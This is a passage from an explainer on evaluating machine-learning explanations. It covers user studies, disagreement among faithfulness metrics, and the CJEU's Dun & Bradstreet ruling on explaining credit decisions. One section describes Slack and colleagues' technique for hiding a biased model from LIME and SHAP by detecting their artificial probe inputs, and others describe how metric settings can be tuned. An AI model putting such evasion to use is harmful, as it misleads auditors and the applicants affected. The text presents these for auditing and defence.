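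Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided the evaluation of explanations into three levels:

- *Application-grounded* tests use real users and real tasks. Loan officers might review applications with the help of explanations while researchers count how many of the model's errors they catch.
- *Human-grounded* tests also use people, who need not be experts, but give them a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output.
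- *Functionally grounded* tests replace people with a formula. Comprehensiveness, infidelity and most of the other metrics above belong here.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the automatic tests were most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the type of explanation. Researchers have usually not waited for that validation, partly because user studies are slow and expensive. Application-level tests can be missing even where the stakes are high. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose cases went through them.

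### Predicting the model before and after

Simulatability tests, in which people predict a model's outputs, also work for attributions and rules, but they are easy to run badly. For example, LIME's explanation of an input displays the predicted probability, so people who see it before predicting the output for that same input can read off the answer.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that avoids this problem. Their *forward simulation* test has four steps:

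1. The participant studies 16 inputs with the correct answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the original 16 inputs again, this time with explanations.
4. They repeat the predictions from step 2.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the estimated benefit of the explanations. In the *counterfactual simulation* test, the participant sees an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and predicts the model's output for the altered version. They do this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

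Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the model was right on half of them. Their income model was right about 83% of the time on ordinary data, so participants could otherwise have scored that high by giving the true answer and ignoring the model. Participants had to answer every question, because letting them skip inputs that an explanation didn't cover would favor a method like Anchors, whose rules cover few inputs.

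The researchers recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions about film reviews and income records. They tested LIME, Anchors, a path across the decision boundary, a model that compares each input with a stored example (a *prototype*), and a composite of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same responses split first by type of data and then by type of test.

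| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two changes were statistically significant, LIME's on income records and the prototype's in the counterfactual test. Even these are uncertain, because ten independent comparisons would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time if no method worked. But the margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points, so most of the apparent failures are compatible with a real gain of 10 points. The experiment therefore gives little reason to assume that an explanation helps, but it doesn't show that the methods are useless.

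An explanation can be correct and still not help people predict a model's output. In one case, the model had classified a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the output for an altered review beginning "A teary film". The anchor no longer applied, so it gave them no information about the new prediction. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right.

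*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses a similar two-phase design for explanations that language models write. Using language models instead of people as judges is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can judge without relying on the explanations.

### Making explanations worse on purpose

If automatic faithfulness scores reflect what people learn from explanations, people should predict a model's outputs better with explanations that score higher. Earlier studies tested this by comparing several explanation methods. In one, by Colin and colleagues, people learned from heatmaps of images and then predicted the model's outputs. How well they did had no clear link to the faithfulness scores, and on some datasets they did worse with higher-scoring explanations. But the methods also differed in how complicated their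 heatmaps looked, which could explain the result.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the faithfulness of the explanations. They generated curves with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A simulated AI classified each curve by its peak or valley, and a heatmap highlighted its location. For some participants, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that it overlapped only partly with the right region. Each of the 200 participants saw one level of overlap, with 20 practice curves followed by 20 test curves. The highlight showed where to look but not which class the AI had chosen.

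| Overlap with the right region | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between 100% and 70% faithfulness clearly mattered. The difference between 70% and 55% had almost no effect, and the data rule out a drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

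The averages combine very different individual results. With perfect highlights, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others were close to guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right. A less faithful explanation therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use it. Perhaps a shifted highlight cuts off part of the peak and includes some of the neighbouring curve, so the highlighted part looks like a slope.

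This is the best evidence here that faithfulness affects understanding, but the percentages don't transfer directly to other metrics. SHAP's 69% in the experiment with altered bird photographs is a share of the total attribution, so it isn't directly comparable to Baer and colleagues' third row, despite the similar number. SHAP's errors also may not resemble a highlight shifted to one side. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a 70% explanation is better than none.

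### Feeling informed

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helped them, so researchers can't save effort by simply asking. Hase and Bansal's participants rated explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed the reasons for a prediction. On income records, the composite explanations scored 5.10, second only to LIME, but improved participants' accuracy at predicting the model's output by only 0.3 points. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings may not have indicated at all who would predict correctly.

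Baer and colleagues found something similar. With perfect highlights, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although the group performed barely better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the highlights were perfect (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly hardly at all otherwise. People with misleading explanations therefore couldn't tell from their own sense of understanding that something was wrong.

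Predicting correctly doesn't prove understanding either. Of the 23 participants who did well with perfect highlights, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used. Nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some of these 11 may have understood the pattern but struggled to put it into words.

### Following the model and deciding well

Trust, error detection and the quality of the final decision are separate outcomes. Suppose loan officers review 100 applications and the model is right about 80. Without explanations, the officers overrule 10 of its 20 errors, but also 10 of its correct decisions. With explanations, they trust it more and overrule only two errors and two correct decisions. They catch fewer errors, but 80 of the final decisions are correct in both cases.

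| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officers follow the model | 80% | 96% |
| Errors that they catch | 50% | 10% |
| Final decisions that are right | 80% | 80% |

These explanations would look successful if researchers measured trust, and would show no effect if they measured decision quality. But they made things much worse for the applicants whom the model wrongly refused.

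Studies show that these outcomes can change independently. Baer and colleagues cite several in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced excessive reliance and improved decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people and an AI together did better than the AI alone, but explanations helped no more than showing the AI's confidence.

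Much of the research measures trust by asking people whether they trust the AI. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) selected 90 studies, of which 60 used surveys or questionnaires and the rest used qualitative methods such as interviews. Such answers can't show whether people trust the AI when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

The evidence that faithfulness scores predict any of these outcomes is weak. Nguyen and colleagues, cited by Baer and colleagues, found no relationship between automatic scores and how well people and an AI classified images together, though people could often recognise the object without help. In other experiments, wrong explanations led people to make worse decisions, for example when identifying birds. But those explanations contradicted the picture, so the experiments don't show how people respond to plausible false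 explanations.

Faithfulness should matter most for catching errors, but Baer and colleagues' experiment couldn't test this, since their simulated AI never made a mistake. They propose varying the AI's accuracy and the explanation's accuracy separately, which would show whether people notice when a faithful explanation reveals a flawed rule.

### An unfavourable court decision

A study of 859 UK adults shows why researchers' choice of outcome matters. According to UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another got an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got none. Participants gave all their answers on seven-point scales.

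| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable (*cognitive trust*) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process (*affective trust*) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached this result) |

The specific explanation lowered people's intention to appeal by 0.93 points, and the general one, which covered only how the AI worked, lowered it by 0.80. The general explanation was therefore about 86% as effective, even though it gave people no grounds for judging whether their own case was decided correctly. The researchers' analysis also suggests that people were not mainly assessing the reasons, because feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

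The researchers see explanations as a way for courts to strengthen trust and perceived legitimacy. That would be good if the decisions were sound, but the release reports no test of whether participants could tell a faithful explanation from a false one. If false explanations discourage appeals just as effectively, people with good grounds to appeal may not do so, which weakens contestability. The participants also only imagined losing a case, and litigants with money or liberty at stake may behave differently.

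In experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, people saw human judges as fairer than AI judges. This seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on whether the parties could voice their opinions. An explanation that sounds thorough could also affect trust by changing those beliefs, without making the decisions more accurate.

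### When lawyers read the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, including SHAP values. The study found that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information, but with nine completed questionnaires and six interviews, it is too small to rank the methods.

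Experts may also prefer different explanations from those that automatic metrics favour. In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) built a system that reads Indian appeal cases, predicts whether the appeal succeeded and writes a structured explanation. They ran it with four language models, and three practising advocates rated 25 explanations from each on a five-point scale. The researchers also compared the explanations with reference texts by legal experts, using ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words, and BLEU, which measures overlap in short sequences of words. Higher is better in every column, and the ROUGE-1 and BLEU scores are for the larger of two datasets.

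| Language model | Clarity | Link between facts and outcome | Usefulness | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 38.6 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 35.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 38.7 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 32.1 | 3.1 |

The advocates clearly preferred GPT-4o mini, but it came first in none of the 14 automatic comparisons, which covered seven metrics on two datasets. Qwen2.5-7B came first in 10. Some of its leads were tiny, but its BLEU score was more than twice any other model's. Nair and Anish had expected the metrics to be less reliable here because they give higher scores to wording that resembles the reference texts, and Vichara's explanations have a different format. The advocates didn't simply favour the models that predicted best either, since Mistral-7B came second in their ratings and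 last of the four in accuracy.

Neither the advocates nor the metrics tested faithfulness. A high rating for the link between facts and outcome means that the facts seem to justify the outcome, so it measures plausibility. Vichara's input documents also contain the court's own ruling, and the language model writes the explanation after the prediction. The model could therefore give a convincing account of the court's reasons regardless of what led to its own prediction.

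## Whether the metrics agree, and how they can be gamed

Automatic scores can differ from human judgments, as they did for Vichara's explanations. The scores also conflict with each other, and so do the explanations being scored. This makes it hard to choose an explanation even in good faith, and a dishonest lender can exploit it by picking whichever explanation suits it.

### Different methods, different reasons

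For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against refusal. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

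The researchers turned these concerns into measures of agreement. Suppose two methods give these top four features for the same refusal, where a plus means that the feature pushed towards refusal:

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit history (+) | Credit history (+) |
| 2 | Credit inquiries (+) | Credit inquiries (−) |
| 3 | Card inquiries (+) | Card balance (+) |
| 4 | Card balance (+) | Income (+) |

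Three of the four features appear in both lists, so *feature agreement* is 0.75. *Rank agreement* counts only shared features with the same rank, and is 0.50. *Sign agreement* requires the same sign but not the same rank, and is also 0.50. Only credit history has the same rank and sign in both lists, so *signed rank agreement* is 0.25. Two other measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features.

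Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. One test used a neural network trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each. In that test, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it couldn't fall below 0.6, because the researchers compared the top five of seven features and any two sets of five must share at least three.

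On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on both the word and its rank for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or pixels. The rankings from LIME and SHAP, which both scored large patches, had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' records, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input value, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair estimates how fast the score changes with each feature, and the second estimates how much each feature contributed to the score, so their rankings can differ and both be correct. For example, if a model computes $0.1a +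 2b$ and the input is $a = 50$ and $b = 1$, the gradients are 0.1 and 2, so $b$ ranks first by gradient. The contributions relative to zero are 5 and 2, so $a$ ranks first by contribution.

Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule to choose between them, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide.

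### The same explanations with different grades

Faithfulness metrics could settle such disputes if they agreed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether they do, using 10,000 small photographs and a network that classified 86% of them correctly. They used three metrics to score four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the network. The first was AOPC in its usual form, which removes the most important pixels first. The second was a reversed AOPC, which removes the least important pixels first, so lower scores are better. The third correlated each pixel's attribution with the effect of changing that pixel alone.

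When the removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, the method that multiplies gradients by the input ranked first on the usual AOPC and last on the reversed one. With random colours, SHAP ranked first on the usual version. The edge detector was among the best on the reversed version, although it uses no information about the network. It gives low importance to large areas of a single colour, and replacing those areas removes little information that the network uses.

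Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order on different images. They used a statistic from psychological testing, Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The highest value was 0.48, which means that the rankings disagreed 52% as much as random ones would. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently, the highest was 0.37. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. This is not necessarily a flaw in the metric, since one method may suit some images better than others. Either way, a method's average score is a poor guide to how good its explanation of a single case is.

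The metrics also correlated weakly with each other. Across the four attribution methods, the correlation between the single-pixel metric and the usual AOPC ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34. For SHAP, the two versions of AOPC had a correlation of 0.77, but higher is better on one version and lower is better on the other. If the correlation used the raw scores, as it appears to, SHAP tended to do well by one version on the images where it did badly by the other. A likely reason is that the network's confidence drops easily on some images, whichever pixels the tester removes. The researchers stress that they tested one network on one dataset, so their results show only that such metrics can be unreliable.

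Similar conflicts appear with other kinds of data. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared metrics on tabular classification, the setting closest to credit, and found that they disagreed. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail metrics to explanations that four language models wrote for commonsense questions. The metrics disagreed on 48% of the explanations on average. Of about 310 explanations from one Llama model, 131 passed only the first metric and 37 passed only the second, so switching metrics would change the share that counts as faithful by about 30 percentage points.

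The largest comparison is LATEC, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness, on images and three-dimensional data. The researchers tested whether metrics of the same property ranked a method more consistently than chance, using a threshold that random rankings would pass 10% of the time. On images, the metrics usually agreed about some methods, including the version of SHAP that works with any model. For four others, they passed the test in only about 27% of cases. The choice of dataset or network had little effect on how much the metrics disagreed.

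Klein and colleagues propose ranking methods on many metrics and reporting both each method's average rank and how much its ranks vary. The variation is essential because the average can hide disagreement between metrics. Among 17 methods, one that half the metrics rank first and half rank last has an average rank of 9, the same as one that every metric ranks ninth. Using more metrics also makes it harder to get a desired result by picking a particular metric. However, if most of the metrics are removal tests, the average still has the weaknesses of removal tests.

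Agreement between metrics doesn't show that they are right, either. LATEC's three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues suspect that all three are misleading for large images. The metrics treat each pixel separately, so they rate a compact highlighted region as more complex than a few scattered pixels.

Metrics of different properties can disagree without this being a problem. Pereira and colleagues' study of 32 tabular datasets combined two metrics of faithfulness with two of stability and one of complexity. An explanation can be stable but false, like the letters that gave a short credit history as the reason for every refusal. Conflicts need resolving when the metrics are supposed to measure the same property.

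### Testing the metrics themselves

One response is to test the metrics and discard those that fail. MetaQuantus, which Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, tests a metric by changing the input or the model's weights. A minor change leaves the prediction intact, so the metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should stay roughly the same. A disruptive change should alter the scores, and the resulting explanations should score worse than the originals. MetaQuantus averages four consistency scores between 0 and 1, one for scores and one for rankings under each kind of change.

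The test needs both minor and disruptive changes. A useless metric that gave every explanation 0.7 would be perfectly stable under minor changes but would not react to disruptive ones, so its overall result would be about 0.5. An average near 0.5 is therefore unimpressive.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more direct test called diagnosticity, which measures how often a metric gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations. This requires knowing which explanation is more faithful. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Chan and colleagues treated random explanations as unfaithful and non-random ones as faithful, and found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness separated them best. But Hooker and colleagues' retraining test showed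 that non-random explanations can be as bad as random ones. Causal Diagnosticity, the later version for language models, avoids this assumption by planting the facts that a faithful explanation should cite.

These tests can eliminate metrics that react to noise or fail to detect damage, but they can't resolve every conflict between the metrics that pass. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scored best on diagnosticity, yet they ranked the explanations of the duplicated late payment in opposite orders.

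### What each metric takes for granted

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are to be expected, because "faithful" leaves several choices open. They write a metric in a general form:

$$\text{faithfulness}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

$e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ the tester compares with the original, $\ell$ grades the model's response to each, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades into one number. Comprehensiveness compares the original with a single altered input, which lacks the named features, and counts a drop in the model's score as favourable. AOPC grades responses in the same way but averages over several removals. PGI counts both drops and rises as favourable.

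They sort eight existing metrics into three groups by what each expects of a faithful explanation:

| Group | What should happen if the explanation is faithful | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attribution's numbers predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the named features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
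| Retained support and invariance | The named features alone keep the score high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion area, PGU |

A small example shows that metrics from different groups can conflict even when nothing goes wrong with the measurement. A model with four features gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Shanklin and colleagues compare three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale:

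| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. All nine numbers are exact, so more data or better estimates would not change the result. Which attribution to use depends on whether the explanation is meant to predict the effects of small changes, identify features that are enough for the decision, or identify features that the decision depended on.

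Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, share one idea but specify it differently for different uses, or agree on exactly what to measure but measure it with different errors. The researchers think the second possibility best explains the conflicts between these eight metrics. All eight judge an explanation by the model's scores on altered inputs, but they test different claims. Because faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, checking whether a list of features is faithful requires knowing what the list claims about those features.

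This argument is convincing for the four-feature model, but it partly depends on which metrics the framework includes. Each must evaluate a fixed model using its scores on the original and altered inputs. This excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and a standard based on the model's internal computation would need different evidence. So it isn't surprising that the remaining metrics share an idea of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, and acknowledge that the three sources can occur together.

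### Better metrics or a clearer question

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that the field is held back by evaluation that is inconsistent and can be manipulated. They hope that better metrics will solve the problem, and they call for standard metrics, benchmarks for sectors such as finance, and cooperation between researchers, companies and regulators.

Miró-Nicolau and others are more pessimistic, concluding in a study quoted by Shanklin and colleagues that fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They tested the metrics on decision trees, for which they could construct perfectly faithful explanations. Even the best metric was 30% away from the value that such an explanation should get. That is a serious failure for anyone setting a pass mark, though a metric with the wrong scale could still rank explanations correctly.

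Both views are right about part of the problem. If a metric gives an edge detector a high score, or its ranking changes with the replacement colour, researchers can study the fault and perhaps fix it. But validation can't determine whether an applicant needs to know what the decision depended on or what was enough to produce it. That has to be settled first, and then validation can identify the metric that best measures the chosen quantity. Seth and Sankarapu partly accept this, since they want metrics that suit each use case, but a standard for a whole sector may still cover several questions that need different metrics.

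### What SHAP values can't establish

Even an attribution that everyone accepts as correct may not answer a person's question. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about this in 2024 for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its score at the reference (or its average score over several references). A method is *linear*, in the sense the theorem requires, if each feature's attribution comes only from that feature's own function when the score is a sum of single-feature functions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

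Take an applicant with five recent credit inquiries, and a reference applicant with none. A higher score is closer to refusal, and two invented models use only this feature:

| Inquiries | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Second model | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Completeness requires an attribution of 3 − 0 = 3 for both models. With one inquiry fewer, the applicant's score would fall to 2.4 under the first model and rise to 4 under the second. The applicant therefore can't tell from the attribution which way the score would move. Linearity extends the problem to models that add up many such functions, since each feature's attribution again depends only on the values at the two ends.

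The theorem considers somebody who uses the attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the score. Let *sensitivity* be the probability of answering yes when the truth is yes, and *specificity* the probability of answering no when the truth is no. Flipping a coin gives

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} = 1$$

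and no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee more than that. This holds under some conditions. The possible models must be flexible enough to bend between the reference and the applicant, as neural networks are. The question must concern a neighbourhood of the input that doesn't contain the whole reference. And the guarantee has to cover every model in the class, including the least convenient ones.

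The result is therefore weaker than the claim that SHAP is no better than guessing. If a lender's model is known to be linear, the attribution and the direction of the difference from the reference show which way each feature pushes. The theorem concerns what people can infer from SHAP's output. SHAP has both of the properties at issue, although Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once. The SHAP values are also correct, since 3 is the difference from the reference in both models.

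Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. Running the model with four inquiries instead of five would answer the applicant's question in one step. The theorem doesn't cover methods without the two properties, such as plain gradients, but this isn't evidence that they are reliable.

### A model that recognises the explainer

All of this assumes that the lender wants its explanations to be faithful. In 2020, Slack and colleagues demonstrated a way to cheat. LIME and SHAP learn about a model by running it on artificial inputs, which often look different from real records. A dishonest lender can train a detector to recognise them, and then combine two models:

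$$\text{system}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{biased model}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real applicant} \\ \text{harmless model}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks artificial} \end{cases}$$

Real applicants get the biased decision, but the explanation mostly describes the harmless model. Slack and colleagues built such systems on data about defendants, crime and credit, and hid the systems' use of attributes such as race and gender. This worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

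Suppose the biased model refuses everyone from certain postcodes, and the harmless model refuses everyone with three or more recent inquiries. LIME generates 1,000 artificial applicants, weighted equally for simplicity. Half of them have one of those postcodes and, independently, half have three or more inquiries. If the detector recognises 980 of them as artificial, LIME's weights will be about 0.98 for inquiries and 0.02 for postcode.

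A fidelity score would make the problem worse. A surrogate that uses only inquiries agrees with the system on the 980 artificial-looking applicants and, by chance, on about 10 of the other 20, so its agreement is 99%. Among real applicants, it is 50% if postcodes and inquiries are also independent and evenly split. Removal tests have the same weakness whenever their altered inputs look artificial.

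An auditor who can inspect the deployed code has a good chance of finding the detector, although a lender could train a single network to imitate the whole arrangement. An auditor who can only query the system should use real records, because made-up ones may trigger the harmless model. The lender's past decisions are particularly useful. If applicants with similar finances were refused in some postcodes and approved in others, an explanation that names only inquiries is incomplete. The auditor also needs proof that the system they are querying makes the actual decisions.

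### Choosing a convenient explanation

A lender that can choose among explanations doesn't need to rig its model. It wants its refusals to stand, and it chooses the explanation method, the reference and the settings. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that this freedom to choose makes after-the-fact explanations unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. Shanklin and colleagues express the concern that the ambiguity lets providers select explanations that are hard to contest.

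Each candidate may be a correct answer to some question. For the refused applicant in the Wells Fargo example, credit history's share could be 60% or zero, depending on the reference. Three methods, five references and four settings would give a lender 60 explanations of one refusal. A lender that wanted to hide the role of postcode would need only one that left it out of the top four features. If each explanation had a 5% chance of leaving it out, independently of the others, the probability that at least one did so would be $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. The real figure would probably be lower, because explanations of the same decision tend to resemble each other.

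The applicant can't detect this from the letter. If the lender discloses its method, reference and settings, someone with access to the model can reproduce the explanation, but this doesn't reveal the 59 that the lender discarded. A stronger safeguard is for the lender to commit to one procedure before making any decisions, apply it to every refusal, and keep records that an auditor can check. The lender could still have tried many procedures on old applications and kept the most convenient. To find out, the auditor has to run other reasonable procedures, which requires access to the model and the reference data.

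### Tuning the evaluation

Seth and Sankarapu's list of ways to manipulate metrics includes adjusting evaluation settings to get a desired result and optimising explanations for a particular metric. Tomsett and colleagues' results illustrate the first. Someone selling SHAP explanations could report AOPC with random colours, where SHAP came first, and someone selling the gradient-times-input method could report it with average colours, without either of them falsifying any numbers.

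A researcher who tries several replacement values and keeps the one that gives "sensible" results may favour their own method without realising it. Readers can check for this only if the researcher reports the results for the other settings or fixed the settings before seeing any scores. For a commercial system, an outside evaluator should choose the metric, the replacement values and the test cases. They would need access to the model and the explanation program, since they couldn't tell from the lender's table of scores which tests the lender had left out.

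Training an explanation method to do well on a metric is harder to judge. Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith, a framework that trains an explainer on a combination of ten faithfulness metrics. This may produce better explanations, but a high score on those metrics is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. If developers disclose the training objective, evaluators can choose a different kind of test, such as one that uses a planted feature.

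Developers can also train the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this openly and lets the developer control how much the methods disagree. The aim is reasonable, since conflicting explanations confuse people. But after such training, agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that either is faithful, because both could miss the same things. An auditor would need to know about the training objective to avoid counting the second explanation as independent confirmation of the first.

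## What the law requires of an explanation

Several laws require a lender to explain a refusal, and some require the explanation to describe what the lender really did. A lender that could generate 60 explanations of one refusal therefore can't send whichever it likes. None of the laws below sets a minimum score for an explanation.

| Rule | Who explains, and to whom | What they must explain | Wording that bears on accuracy |
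|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (EU) | Whoever makes a fully automated decision, to the person affected, on request | How the system used the person's data to reach the result | The procedure and principles "actually applied" |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 (EU) | The lender, to the consumer, on request | The assessment of creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated part | "Clear and comprehensible" |
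| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The organisation using a high-risk AI system, to the person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" |
| Regulation B (US) | The lender, to the applicant | The principal reasons for the refusal | Reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" |
| Automated decision rules (California) | The business, to the consumer, on request | The system's logic and the outcome | The consumer must be able to understand how the system used their data |
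| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | The company using the system, to the person refused | The decision and the system's part in it | Plain language |

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The main European judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. CK asked how the agency had reached this result. It sent her a score, said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed the rest was a trade secret. The information it sent also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which didn't fit the refusal.

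CK relied on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to CK. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to hand over the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, which would have let CK check whether the formula she had been given was the one in use.

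The CJEU required less than this. CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because most people couldn't understand them. The agency can't refuse to explain its system because it is complex. For credit profiles like CK's, the court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, which tells the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

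The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the agency told CK that it weighted her data equally when it had not, it hasn't met its duty, however clear its letter is. The CJEU said the agency must explain the difference between the result it gave her and the result that led to the refusal.

It is less clear how CK would find out that an explanation was false. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let her determine that the decision was really based on it. The CJEU pointed to her separate right to check that her personal data are correct. That right doesn't solve the problem, because an agency can hold the correct date of birth and address and still misdescribe how it used them.

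The suggestion about different data also allows many true answers. For the refused applicant in the Wells Fargo example, "two credit inquiries instead of three" would be true, but so would other combinations of changes. The court didn't say which of them an agency should choose, or how many.

The part of the judgment on trade secrets may be more useful for checking explanations. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. An affected person may therefore receive a short explanation while a court receives the formula, which makes the court much better able to check the explanation against the formula.

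### Which decisions count

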